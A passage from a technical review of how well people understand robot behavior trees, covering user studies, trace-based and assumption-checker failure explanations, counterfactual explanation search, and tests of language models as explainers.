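| No language model | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| No assistant | 30.2 | 59.3 |

The researchers also ran the full assistant without anyone editing its trees, using the goals the participants had set and the time they had left. It scored 88.1, so people with the assistant did slightly but significantly better than the assistant alone.

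This result shows that people can improve a tree that a machine suggests. It doesn't show that they understand the tree, because participants could run any version in the simulator, look at the score and try again. The BETR-GUI paper says that readability makes both editing and validation possible, but its experiment tested only editing. The score also penalizes trees that are large or deep, or in which control jumps back to an action further left, on the assumption that such trees are harder to read. These penalties may well make trees easier to follow, but the experiment didn't test that on readers.

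Many participants said the work was difficult at first. One wrote, "Took me a while to get the fallback nodes". Scores rose by about 7 points from one task to the next, and people who already knew behavior trees did better.

Some participants refused to load a suggested tree that solved the task, saying they could do better, and then failed to find any solution. The interface had shown them that the suggestion reached the goal, so they probably refused more because they distrusted the assistant than because they misread the tree. A bad version of the assistant could also cause distrust. One participant wrote, "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again."

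In *Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations*, Scherf, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) worked with 20 people, most of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each person showed a robot arm three times how to throw an empty carton into a trash can. A trained classifier divided videos of the demonstrations into actions, such as grasping the carton, and a program built a behavior tree from these. The tree's conditions were ranges of distances taken from the demonstrations, such as the distance between the hand and the carton. When a distance fell outside its range, the robot asked the person through a tablet whether it was doing the right thing, and the program adjusted the tree to fit the answer.

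The classifier made a mistake in at least one demonstration for 10 of the participants. Participants whose demonstrations didn't produce a tree continued with a prepared one. With help from its user, the robot completed the task in every case. For the trees built from demonstrations, the average number of corrected conditions fell from about 6.6 in the first run to 1.9 in the second. Participants rated the experience favorably overall.

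These participants are more like the robot's eventual users than the engineering students in the other experiments. However, they only answered questions about the robot's actions, and the method would have worked equally well if they had never seen the tree diagram. Their satisfaction and successful corrections are therefore not evidence that people understand behavior trees.

### Predicting what a system will do

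Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, tested people's predictions directly, but used decision trees rather than behavior trees. Decision trees are nested yes-or-no questions, without ticks, a running status or control nodes. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, describe the same experiment and discuss the gap between how useful an explanation seems and how useful it is.

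The 231 participants, recruited online, watched a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car on a highway, followed by four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options and rated their confidence. In the second round, they did the same tasks with an explanation of the car's rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, text generated from a template, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four expressed the same rules. Finally, participants filled in a questionnaire about the explanation.

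The researchers counted the correct answers in the second round and also calculated a score for how much each person had improved:

```
score = Σ c₂ₙ δ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙ δ₁ₙ        (n = 1, …, 4)
```

Here c₁ₙ and c₂ₙ are the person's confidence in their answer to question n in the first and second rounds, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone gets two answers right and two wrong in the first round, all with confidence 0.6. Their first sum is 0. With the explanation, they get three right with confidence 0.8 and one wrong with confidence 0.4, so the second sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and their score is also 2. Becoming more confident raises the score only when the person is right.

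On a four-question test, people with the decision tree answered about 1.3 more questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Compared with the simplified text, improvement scores were 2.5 points higher with the decision tree and 1.4 points higher with the program. A diagram of a system's rules can therefore help people predict what it will do.

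On the questionnaire, participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the decision tree, even though they predicted the car's actions better with the tree. If ratings can favor the format that helps less, then the agreement of 79% of practitioners that behavior trees are readable doesn't show how well people understand them. Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that explanations people can't follow may create a false sense of security, because people relying on them won't be able to spot likely failures.

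Opinions also depended on whether the car did well. Some participants had seen an opening video in which it reached the finish, and others one in which it crashed, although it followed the same policy in both. Those who saw it finish had a more positive attitude toward the explanation, but the video had no significant effect on how well participants predicted. Practitioners' opinions of trees might similarly depend partly on whether their robots work.

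The decision tree's advantage did not extend to participants with little computer science experience, who had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some found the program discouraging, and one said it made them "second guess" an answer. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that no single format is likely to suit all users.

The evidence on behavior trees is limited because much of it comes from technical people. Most participants in the BETR-GUI experiment were engineers, programmers or students of those subjects, and the survey respondents worked in robotics. Paxton and colleagues wanted users with a technical education and excluded three novices who lacked one. A warehouse supervisor or an outside inspector may have a very different background, and might understand a plain written account of the robot's rules better than its tree.

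The result for decision trees applies best to questions such as "What will the robot do if a person is near and a parcel is visible?", which a reader can answer from a memoryless behavior tree much as they would from a decision tree. The participants didn't encounter the features that make behavior trees harder to read, such as an action that is interrupted by a condition in a distant part of the tree, or a sequence that resumes where it left off. A supervisor who reads the parcel robot's branches perfectly could still predict the wrong action if they don't know which nodes have memory.

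### Opaque leaves and unreported faults

The decision tree in the highway experiment contained the car's complete rules, and each branch ended in a simple driving action. None of the behavior-tree experiments compared an ordinary leaf with a trained neural network in the same position. BETR-GUI used simulated skills with fixed rules, and its robot attached objects to its gripper without learning how to hold them. Scherf and colleagues used their trained classifier to build the tree, not to run it. The conditions it helped produce came from data, but each listed its measured distance and the permitted range, so a reader could at least see what the robot was checking.

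The closest evidence is from CoSTAR, where people used the same editor with different kinds of leaves. Paxton and colleagues report that people with Simple leaves found the robot predictable, though tedious to program. Those with Motion Planning or Relative Motion leaves often couldn't predict or explain what the robot would do. One participant said that the robot "spazzed out". Planned paths and detected object positions depended on calculations that the tree didn't show, so knowing the order of the leaves didn't help people predict them.

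The usability ratings hardly reflected this difficulty. The Motion Planning group gave CoSTAR 74.2 and the Simple group gave it 73.8. People can evidently like a tree editor even when they cannot predict how the robot they are programming will behave.

SmartMove's leaves did even more that the tree didn't show. To grasp a block, the robot listed the possible grips on every block that met the description, sorted them by distance and planned a path to the best one it could reach. Yet people found these leaves more predictable than those of Motion Planning or Relative Motion, perhaps because they already thought about the task in terms like "grasp a block on the right". So a leaf with complicated workings can be easy to predict if its label matches what it does.

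Even then, SmartMove users misunderstood the leaves. Many thought they had to teach a new grasp for every block, when one was enough. Others didn't realize they did have to teach a new position for every block they put down. Descriptions such as "left of" could also be unclear. One person couldn't work out why the next block counted as on the left and knew only that the program worked. The researchers watched and interviewed a few people in each group and didn't score anyone's predictions. They also couldn't isolate the effect of hidden workings, because the four sets of leaves differed in how much work they required and what they could do.

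A short explanation could have corrected most of these mistakes, because SmartMove's rule of preferring the closest suitable grip fits in a sentence. If a leaf is a trained network such as PersonNear?, nobody may be able to state a comparable rule for when it will recognize a person. None of the practitioner survey's eight topics concerned trained components.

The studies also provide little evidence about how well people find faults, which is much of an inspector's job. An inspector has to notice faults that no simulator or robot has reported. In the BETR-GUI experiment, people had to repair their own trees, but the simulator showed them which nodes had failed and scored every attempt. In the trash experiment, the robot detected that something was wrong and asked for help. One person confused the actions Move-to-Trash and Move-to-Trashcan when answering. The same condition kept failing,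 and the person noticed the mistake because the robot asked again.

A test of that skill would give people a tree with a planted fault and a requirement to check, without telling them whether anything is wrong. If the researcher swapped the first two branches of the parcel tree, a careful reader could find the fault in the diagram. If the researcher instead replaced PersonNear? with a network that fails to recognize crouching people, the diagram would not change, and even a reader who understood it perfectly could not use it to tell the faulty robot from the correct one.

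## Explanations read from the execution trace

A supervisor who cannot follow a behavior tree may still understand a sentence about it. When the parcel robot's arm stops, they could ask why, and software could generate an answer in English from the tree and its execution trace. The argument for transparency depends on traces explaining the system's decisions, so it matters what these answers contain and whether they help people work out what happened.

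Han and colleagues, who believe they were the first to generate explanations from behavior trees, fill sentence templates with the names engineers gave the nodes. Their programs don't need a language model and don't inspect what a leaf does internally.

### From the current leaf to an answer

Working trees contain many nodes that would only clutter an explanation, such as retry decorators. Han and colleagues therefore leave out decorators and any control node that has a child with the same name. The simplified tree consists of a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The goal is the root, and the subgoals are the large subtrees below it. Each subgoal consists of steps, which may contain further steps, and the lowest steps consist of actions, which are the leaves. In the gearbox task, for example, one subgoal is to go and pick up a screw. Its steps are driving to the screw station, detecting a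 screw and picking it up. The detection step has three actions: the robot raises its torso, looks at the table and runs its detector.

The program also has to track which leaf is running, so it monitors changes of status. Han and colleagues let conditions return "running", which the usual rules forbid, because a check in the physical world can take a while. For example, a robot may have to search for a path around obstacles to find out whether it can reach a screw.

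The program finds most answers by moving up or down the tree from the current leaf. The parcel robot's control nodes have no names, so here is its tree again with a name for every node and the first two branches marked as subgoals:

```
move parcels to shelf        Fallback (goal)
├── keep people safe         Sequence (subgoal)
│   ├── check for people     PersonNear?
│   └── stop arm             Stop
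├── shelve parcel            Sequence (subgoal)
│   ├── look for parcel      ParcelVisible?
│   ├── grasp parcel         Grasp
│   └── place parcel         Place
└── ask for help             AskForHelp
```

While Grasp is running, the method gives these answers:

| Question | How the program finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | It takes the name of the current leaf. | I grasp parcel. |
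| Why are you doing this? | It climbs to the nearest ancestor that has a different name and is not a decorator. | I grasp parcel in order to shelve parcel. |
| What is your subgoal? | It climbs to the nearest subgoal. | My subgoal is to shelve parcel. |
| What is your goal? | It takes the name of the root. | My overall goal is to move parcels to shelf. |
| How do you achieve your subgoal? | It searches down from the subgoal and lists the first named node on each branch. | To achieve the subgoal "shelve parcel," I need to do 3 steps: look for parcel, grasp parcel, place parcel. |

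The templates insert node names unchanged, so the grammar is clumsy and the names limit what the answers can convey. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the resulting sentence is "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger."

The parcel robot's answer to "How do you achieve your goal?" is misleading. The search goes down from the root and lists three steps: keep people safe, shelve parcel, ask for help. But the root is a fallback, so these are alternatives, and the robot never asks for help when nothing goes wrong. The search skips decorators but treats sequences and fallbacks alike. A second template for fallbacks would fix this.

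The "why" answer has a less obvious weakness. When a worker walks up and Stop starts running, the answer becomes "I stop arm in order to keep people safe." That reason comes entirely from the name of the branch. The tree selected Stop because PersonNear? returned success, but the answer leaves this out because PersonNear? is a sibling of Stop, and the climb visits only ancestors. If an engineer had named the branch "save battery," the robot would behave the same way but explain that it had stopped the arm in order to save battery.

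*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* notes that Han and colleagues' "why" answer refers to a single ancestor and leaves out the other nodes whose results led there. It describes a later method by Petter Ögren and Jens Alfredson (2023) that does include such conditions, but the engineer has to build the tree in a particular form, with explicit conditions for what each action needs and achieves. Neither method can answer a question about something the robot did not do. Answering that kind of question requires a causal model of the tree.

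Sometimes the tree doesn't contain the reason for an action. Han and colleagues' second example is a simulated taxi that takes a detour to avoid a toll. A planning algorithm worked out the cheapest route, and a program turned it into a tree of moves. The system's answer to why the taxi is moving right is "I move right in order to navigate to passenger," which would be equally true of the shorter route through the toll. For people who expected the shorter route, Han and colleagues propose showing the taxi's tree beside a tree of the expected route, with the differing moves highlighted. This shows where the routes differ, but the viewer still has to guess that the toll is the reason.

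### Answering "What went wrong?"

To explain a failure, the program moves up the tree from the current node, looking for either a fallback whose first child has failed or a retry decorator that has already used an attempt. It then searches below that node for a failed leaf and puts the leaf's name into a template. In the gearbox task, where the robot has to insert a gear into a machine's chuck (the clamp that holds the gear), one answer is "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed."

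Now suppose that nobody is near the parcel robot, the parcel slips, and the robot asks for help. The trace for that tick is:

| Leaf | Status |
|---|---|
| PersonNear? | failure |
| ParcelVisible? | success |
| Grasp | failure |
| AskForHelp | running |

The program climbs from AskForHelp to the root, which is a fallback whose first child has failed. It searches from the left for a failed leaf and finds PersonNear?. The answer is "I could not move parcels to shelf because check for people failed." A supervisor would probably suspect the camera, although the check worked correctly and the parcel was the problem.

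The error arises because a condition uses the same status for "no" and for "something is wrong." In the gearbox tree, the first child of a fallback is the preferred way of doing a job and the later children are backups, so the first child's failure is a sign of trouble. In the parcel tree, the first child is a guard, and its failure is a good sign. An engineer could avoid the mistake by moving AskForHelp into the shelving branch, as a backup for the sequence there. This would not change the robot's behavior, but it would replace the false explanation with a correct one: "I could not shelve parcel because grasp parcel failed."

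If every leaf has returned success, the program finds no sign of trouble and answers "Nothing went wrong." Han and colleagues describe a situation where this answer would be false. Two of the gearbox parts are hard to tell apart by height with a noisy depth sensor, so the robot may pick up the wrong one without detecting the mistake.

Han and colleagues checked their answers on worked examples but did not test them on users. They point out that nobody had established which questions people want to ask a robot.

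### Predicting the next action

*What Will You Do Next?* (Barkouki, Chuang and Robinson, 2024) extended the method to questions about future actions, such as what the robot will do next if its current action succeeds. The answers come from the structure of the tree. For the parcel robot, the program can assume a status for Grasp and apply the rules of the control nodes to find the next action, which is Place after a success and AskForHelp after a failure.

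Behavior trees suit this kind of question well because the rules are fixed and the branch names don't affect the prediction. But the answer depends on more than the result of Grasp. It will be wrong if a worker walks up first, and even a correct answer may soon become wrong if the gripper then blocks the camera's view. The prediction also doesn't include how likely the grasp is to succeed.

### Do trace-based explanations help people?

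*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that tested explanations of failures. The researchers recruited 224 people and analyzed answers from 186, excluding the others mostly for failing attention checks. The participants were 20 to 73 years old and, on average, rated their own experience with robots slightly below neutral.

The videos showed a mobile robot with one arm, which had to take a screw from a bin and put it into a caddy, a tray for the parts of a gearbox kit. The task failed for one of three reasons: the bin was empty, the experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach. The robot then announced the problem in one of three ways:

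| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | I could not complete my task. |
| Trace-based | I could not [failed subgoal] because I was not able to [failed action]. |
| Assumption checker | [Violated assumption], so I will not be able to [subgoal]. |

The trace-based message is similar to those of Han and colleagues. For the third message, the researchers added nodes to the tree called assumption checkers, which test whether something the robot relies on is true. They call the trace-based system reactive, because it can give a message only after an action has failed, and they call the system with checkers proactive.

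There were nine videos, one for each combination of failure and message. Each participant watched three of them and so saw every failure once and every message once. About 60 people saw each video. Afterward, they chose the cause of the failure from a list. The shares who chose correctly were:

| Failure | No explanation | Trace-based | Assumption checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
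| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| All three together | 39% | 45% | 73% |

Overall, trace-based explanations raised the share of correct answers by only 6 percentage points, while the explanations from assumption checkers raised it by 34.

For the empty bin, one of the wrong options was that the robot could not detect the screws "that were in the screw bin." Only 5% chose it when the robot gave no explanation, compared with 52% after the trace-based explanation and 27% after the checker's. Without an explanation, the most common answer was "Not Sure," at 26%. After the trace-based explanation, at most 10% gave any answer other than this one or the correct one. The trace-based explanation thus left fewer people unsure, but more of them chose this wrong answer than the correct one.

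This happens because the leaf that looks for a screw returns the same failure whether the bin is empty or a faulty camera misses the screws in a full one. A program that reads only the trace can name the leaf but cannot tell an absent object from a failed sensor. The template makes this worse by reporting a failed detection as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." In ordinary English, someone who was "not able to detect" a thing usually failed to notice something that was there. "I looked for a screw and found none" would fit the same trace and might have misled fewer people, although the experiment did not include other wordings.

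Someone who has to help the robot needs to know why an action failed. LeMasurier and colleagues give the example of a coworker who keeps the robot supplied with screws. If the robot fails to pick one up, the coworker may need to move the container because the screw is too far away, or clear the camera's view because something is blocking it. The coworker can't tell which from the name of the failed action.

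When the caddy was out of reach, the trace-based explanation did less harm. The robot had already detected the caddy, but 24% of people wrongly blamed detection after the trace-based explanation, compared with 40% after no explanation and 9% after the checker's explanation. Still, only 39% found the true cause. When the experimenter moved the bin, the trace-based explanation made no significant difference. Most people identified the cause whatever the robot told them, presumably because they had watched it happen.

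LeMasurier and colleagues report significant differences between no explanation and the trace-based explanation for the other two failures, but their tests compared all the answers, including the wrong ones. For the empty bin, much of the difference came from people who blamed the detector. With about 60 people per video, the rise in correct answers from 24% to 38% could easily be due to chance.

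Participants' opinions improved much more clearly than their answers did. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | No explanation | Trace-based | Assumption checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in own answer about the cause | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Perceived intelligence of the robot | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |

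All the differences within each row are statistically significant. People who heard a trace-based explanation felt it had helped, trusted the robot more and were more confident in their answers, but they were barely more likely to be right. LeMasurier and colleagues report average confidence for each type of message but not separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how confident the people who blamed the detector were.

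Another result suggests caution about all these ratings. People rated the robot's timing as more appropriate when it gave a trace-based explanation than when it gave none (4.35 against 3.76), though it spoke at the same point in the video in both cases. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people may expect a less detailed message to come sooner. People who liked an explanation may also have rated everything about it more highly.

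The checkers' explanations scored best on every measure, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred them, while 49 preferred the trace-based ones. Part of this advantage comes from the study's design. The checker's message states the violated assumption, and participants were then asked for the cause of the failure. The message could also come earlier, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of better information and better timing on trust. In all three failures, the tree also contained a checker for what went wrong.

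### Assumption checkers and the people who write them

Every robot program makes assumptions it does not verify. For instance, a program that plans a path to a screw assumes the screw is still where the camera located it. An assumption checker is a leaf that tests one such assumption while the tree runs.

LeMasurier and colleagues show their screw-detection subtree, which has eleven nodes: three actions, two control nodes and six checkers. One checker sits in a memoryless sequence, so the tree rechecks at every tick whether images from the robot's head camera are up to date. Another tests a precondition, which must hold before its action starts, and the remaining four test postconditions, which should hold after an action finishes. If an action fails or a checker finds a violation, a decorator retries the whole subtree, up to three times. The explanation program takes its reason from the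 description attached to the violated assumption.

A checker can separate causes that look the same in an ordinary trace because it brings in additional evidence. Suppose ParcelVisible? keeps returning failure. An engineer could print a marker at each corner of the table and add two checkers, one for the age of the camera image and one for the markers:

| Is the image recent? | Are all four markers visible? | Explanation |
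|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | The camera has stopped sending images. |
| Yes | No | Something is blocking the view of the table. |
| Yes | Yes | There is no parcel on the table. |

The last explanation is still an inference. The detector could miss a parcel in unusual wrapping even in full view, and the robot would then wrongly report that the table was empty. To rule this out, the engineer would need evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as a reading from a scale under the table.

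LeMasurier and colleagues inserted their checkers into the tree by hand and hoped to use machine learning later to work out which checkers belong to which tasks. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, also leave the work to the system's designers, who have to identify the assumptions and write a function to test each one. Each function takes the robot's observations and returns either true or false or a score for how well the assumption fits the situation. With m assumptions, the results at time t form a list:

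```
v(t) = [v₁(t), …, vₘ(t)]
```

A model trained on earlier runs then uses this list to estimate the probability that the robot will complete its task. A prediction from the tree alone does not provide this probability. The approach also works for robots that do not use behavior trees.

Cao and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. They collected 66 runs, trained the model on 47 and tested it on the other 19. The model ranked successful cases above failed ones about 92% of the time, and its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points. At one point in a run, the explanation listed five violated assumptions and gave the chance of success as about 0.05. It also gave the chance as 0.75 if one of those assumptions, "setup_grippable," had held. The model produced this second number from a changed list of assumptions,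 based on a pattern in the earlier runs. Nobody made the block grippable and repeated the run to check it.

Cao and colleagues judged their own explanations and acknowledge that they could follow them because they had written the checkers. Someone else would need plain descriptions of assumptions with names like "hasPossession" or "flip_hay." Cao and colleagues leave those descriptions and a user study to future work.

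Checkers therefore shift much of the task of explaining from the tree to its designers. An explanation can name only a cause that the designers anticipated, wrote a test for and described in plain words. If something else goes wrong, the robot can only name the leaf that failed. Checkers also make up more than half of the nodes in the screw-detection subtree, so a tree that gives better spoken explanations may be harder to read as a diagram.

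For a learned leaf, the designers may not know what to test. An engineer who writes a path planner knows it needs an accurate position for the screw. But a network like PersonNear? may rely on good lighting, an assumption nobody wrote down because it came from the training images.

### Templates against language models

The templates produce poor grammar, so a language model seems like an obvious improvement. One participant in the failure experiment declined to choose among the three messages and asked for a grammatically correct one. *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts the tree, its current state and any violated assumptions into a prompt, so that a language model can answer questions about them. Users can ask any question in their own words, whereas Han and colleagues'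 programs handle only a fixed set.

*Templated vs. Generative* (2024), a user study by LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and three colleagues, compared explanations built from templates with explanations generated by a language model. According to *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, people found the language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy. These ratings do not establish which kind was more accurate.

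Templates also make explanations easier to check. The text in each blank comes from a particular node, so an inspector can check the sentence against the trace. When a template is misleading, as with the empty bin, it misleads in the same way every time, and an engineer who notices can reword it once. A language model's explanation may differ each time, and nothing guarantees that it matches how the tree reached its decision.

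*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* suggests a compromise for its own method, in which a conventional program finds the reasons and a language model only puts them into natural English. The rewording could still change the meaning. If the model changed "I was not able to detect screw" to "I couldn't see the screws in the bin," the sentence would read more naturally, but it would now imply that there were screws in the bin, which is the mistake half of the participants made on their own.

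## Counterfactual explanations of a tree's decisions

When the parcel robot stops in mid-grasp, a supervisor may want to know why it stopped instead of carrying on. Programs that read the trace can't answer this question because they can't work out what the robot would have done in other circumstances. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Tamlin Love, Antonio Andriella and Guillem Alenyà present a method that can answer it. The method looks for something that would have had to be different for the robot to go on grasping, and gives that as the reason.

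The method answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" A, the fact, is what happened, and B, the foil, is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Both must concern the same variables, and they can't both be true. For example, a robot that runs memory exercises shows someone a sequence of symbols, the person repeats it wrongly, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't show the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have shown it again.

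### A causal model of the tree

To find such answers, the program needs a causal model. This is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, together with a rule for computing each variable from those that point to it. Much of the model comes straight from the tree. Every node gets two variables, and some leaves get a third:

- E records whether the node ran during this tick.
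- r is the status the node returned: success, failure, running, or "invalid" if it did not run.
- d is the decision of an action leaf that can choose between several actions.

The root always runs. The other rules restate how ticks move through sequences and fallbacks:

```
first child:                 E = E of its parent
later child of a sequence:   E = true only if the sibling to its left returned success
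later child of a fallback:   E = true only if the sibling to its left returned failure

sequence:   r = success if every child succeeded, otherwise the first other status
fallback:   r = failure if every child failed, otherwise the first other status
any node that did not run:   r = invalid
```

An engineer has to specify how the leaves interact with the world, because the diagram doesn't show this. For each leaf, they declare which variables it reads, which it can change and which actions it can choose. They also supply a model of how the variables affect each other. In the memory exercise, for example, the user's attention and confusion affect their engagement. When a leaf changes a variable, the model adds a new copy of that variable, so a leaf that reads and changes the same variable doesn't create a loop.

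The robot also has to record more than an execution trace does. It logs every variable change as well as every status, so the program can later restore the state at the moment someone asks about.

### Searching for a reason

Suppose for now that PersonNear? is an ordinary condition that reads a distance from a laser scanner and succeeds below 2 meters. ParcelVisible? reads a variable called inView. Each action can do only one thing, so the example needs no decision variables. A worker is standing 1.5 meters away, the parcel is in view, and Stop is running. The supervisor asks why Grasp is not:

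```
why( E(Grasp) = false,  E(Grasp) = true )
```

The program first discards every variable that cannot affect E(Grasp), which leaves twelve. It then sets one of them to a different value, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. If Grasp now runs, the change counts as an explanation. The program then undoes the change and tries the next one.

In this table, the "safety branch" is the sequence containing Stop and the "shelving branch" is the one containing Grasp. For each variable, it shows a change that works, if there is one:

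| Forced change | What follows | Does Grasp run? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: 1.5 m → 3 m | PersonNear? fails, so the shelving branch runs | Yes |
| PersonNear?: success → failure | The safety branch fails, so the shelving branch runs | Yes |
| Stop: running → failure | The safety branch fails, so the shelving branch runs | Yes |
| Safety branch: running → failure | The shelving branch runs | Yes |
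| Shelving branch: not run → run | ParcelVisible? runs and succeeds | Yes |
| ParcelVisible?: not run → run | It succeeds | Yes |
| ParcelVisible?: invalid → success | The sequence moves on to Grasp | Yes |
| inView: true → false | Nothing, because ParcelVisible? does not run | No |
| Root, safety branch, PersonNear? or Stop: run → not run | The safety branch returns invalid, so the fallback does not move on | No |

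The first row is probably the answer the supervisor wants: Grasp isn't running because the worker is 1.5 meters away, and it would run if the worker were 3 meters away. Unlike a template's reason, this one doesn't depend on the branch names.

The third row reveals a fault in the tree. If Stop returned failure, perhaps because a brake did not respond, the safety branch would fail and the fallback would go on to Grasp with a worker beside the arm. A reader of the diagram could easily miss this. The row is a poor answer to the supervisor's question, since Stop hasn't failed, but an inspector would want to know about the fault.

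If no single change works, the program tries pairs, then groups of three, up to a set limit. Suppose the worker is also standing in front of the camera, so the parcel is out of view. Changing the distance no longer makes Grasp run in this model, because ParcelVisible? would run and fail. Forcing ParcelVisible? to return success does make Grasp run. Because the search returns only the smallest explanations, it stops at this single change, and the explanation the supervisor receives doesn't mention the worker.

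They can then ask why ParcelVisible? returned invalid and not success. No single change explains this, so the program tries pairs of changes and finds six that do. All six include having the parcel in view, and the most useful one combines this with a worker 3 meters away. Follow-up questions can also cover earlier ticks, because the variables start each tick with the values they had at the end of the previous one.

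### Tests on simulated trees

Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested whether the search could find a known cause. They ran a tree from a default starting state, changed one variable and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, they asked why, at the first difference, it had not acted as it did in the first run. The search passed if its explanations included the variable they had changed.

The first tests used randomly generated trees with two, four or eight leaves and environments with four to twelve true-or-false variables. Of 1,800 comparisons, 1,113 showed no difference in behavior. In the other 687, the search always found the true cause and took less than 0.4 seconds.

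The second test used a simulated version of the memory-exercise robot, with 33 nodes in its tree and 26 variables in its environment. The causal model built from them has 177 variables and 406 arrows. The default user had good memory, attention and reactions and no frustration. The researchers compared this user with four others, each with one trait set to an extreme, in 50 runs each. Behavior changed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the search again found the cause in all 196, in about half a second on average.

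The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the search tries every single change, including the one that undoes the researchers' alteration. In the random trees, the leaves are deterministic and the causal model follows the same rules as the simulation, so undoing the alteration must restore the default behavior. The tests therefore mainly confirm that the program works as designed, and don't show how well it would work with an environment model that contains mistakes.

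The program can also pass without singling out the true cause. In the memory exercise it returned 9.7 explanations on average and as many as 37. It usually gave one for the very frustrated user but almost 19 for the user with no memory. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the list, for example by how plausible each alternative situation is. This would probably suit a supervisor, but because brakes seldom fail, a plausibility filter might well remove the explanation in which Stop fails and so hide the fault from an inspector.

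### Language models as explainers

A language model can also answer "Why A and not B?", without needing a causal model. Love, Andriella and Alenyà tried this in the memory exercise with phi4, which has 14 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. They gave both models the same information as their own program, including the environment model and the full log, along with examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several:

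| Model | Reasons requested | True cause found | Answers that used a nonexistent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | One | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4 | Several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | One | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the invented variables closely resembled ones in the prompt, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement," but others, like "SequenceEffectiveness," matched nothing in it. The models also often gave the wrong value for a variable they had correctly identified.

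The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because a prompt for one reason allows only one answer, while the search could return 37. With that prompt, DeepSeek-R1 named a variable on the search's list 59% of the time, so some of its misses were valid reasons other than the one the researchers had planted.

Both models are also small and old by current standards. There seems to be no published test of frontier models on behavior trees, but results on similar tasks suggest they would do much better. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tested counterfactual reasoning about how computer programs run. Grok-4 scored 85% to 97%, depending on the set of programs and the scoring method, while the far smaller Jamba Reasoning 3B scored 9% to 31%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended what-if questions to six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect. All six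 did better on science and technology, where fixed mechanisms often determine the consequences. The rules of a behavior tree are simpler than most such mechanisms, so the scores of 6% to 53% are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

Even an accurate model may give a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision, and readers can't tell from the answer alone. One remedy is to have the model test possible reasons before answering. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let language models query a driving simulator before explaining a car's actions, such as a lane change. A model could remove another car or change its behaviour, then see what happened. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 without the simulator wrote that the car had moved left because another car had made space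 for it. With the simulator, it correctly wrote that the other car had got in the way.

The simulator raised the average correctness score of each of the five models tested, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Another language model assigned the scores. The models did badly when a driver behaved irrationally, because they never tried making a car do something irrational. An exhaustive search would test such behavior, as long as the relevant variable is in its causal model.

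Trees have an advantage here because their nodes are obvious things to change. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the steps that caused a language-model agent to fail. It requires agents to log each step's type and dependencies, explaining that ordinary written reasoning has no identifiable points at which to intervene.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà's more recent paper, *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (2026), combines a language model with a causal model. The language model selects which explanation module should handle a question, while the causal model still finds the reasons. In a home-assistance test, the language model selected the correct module in 99.4% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were right.

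### Do counterfactual explanations help people?

No user study has yet tested this method on behavior trees, but the same team earlier tested counterfactual explanations on a simpler robot. In Love, Andriella and Alenyà's *What Would I Do If...?*, the robot stood in the entrance hall of a university building for four days and tried to start conversations with passersby. People who approached it saw a picture of its latest decision. One group read only what the robot had done, a second also read why, and a third read both of these plus a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have addressed Person B if Person A had been looking elsewhere. All three groups then predicted what the robot would do in a slightly different scene.

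The 92 participants answered one question each, which scored 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 for "I don't know." The average score was 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. Love and colleagues report that the reason helped significantly and that adding the counterfactual canceled the benefit, perhaps because there was too much to take in. But each group had only about 30 people and scores varied widely (the standard deviation was about 0.9 in each group), so this is weak evidence for either effect.

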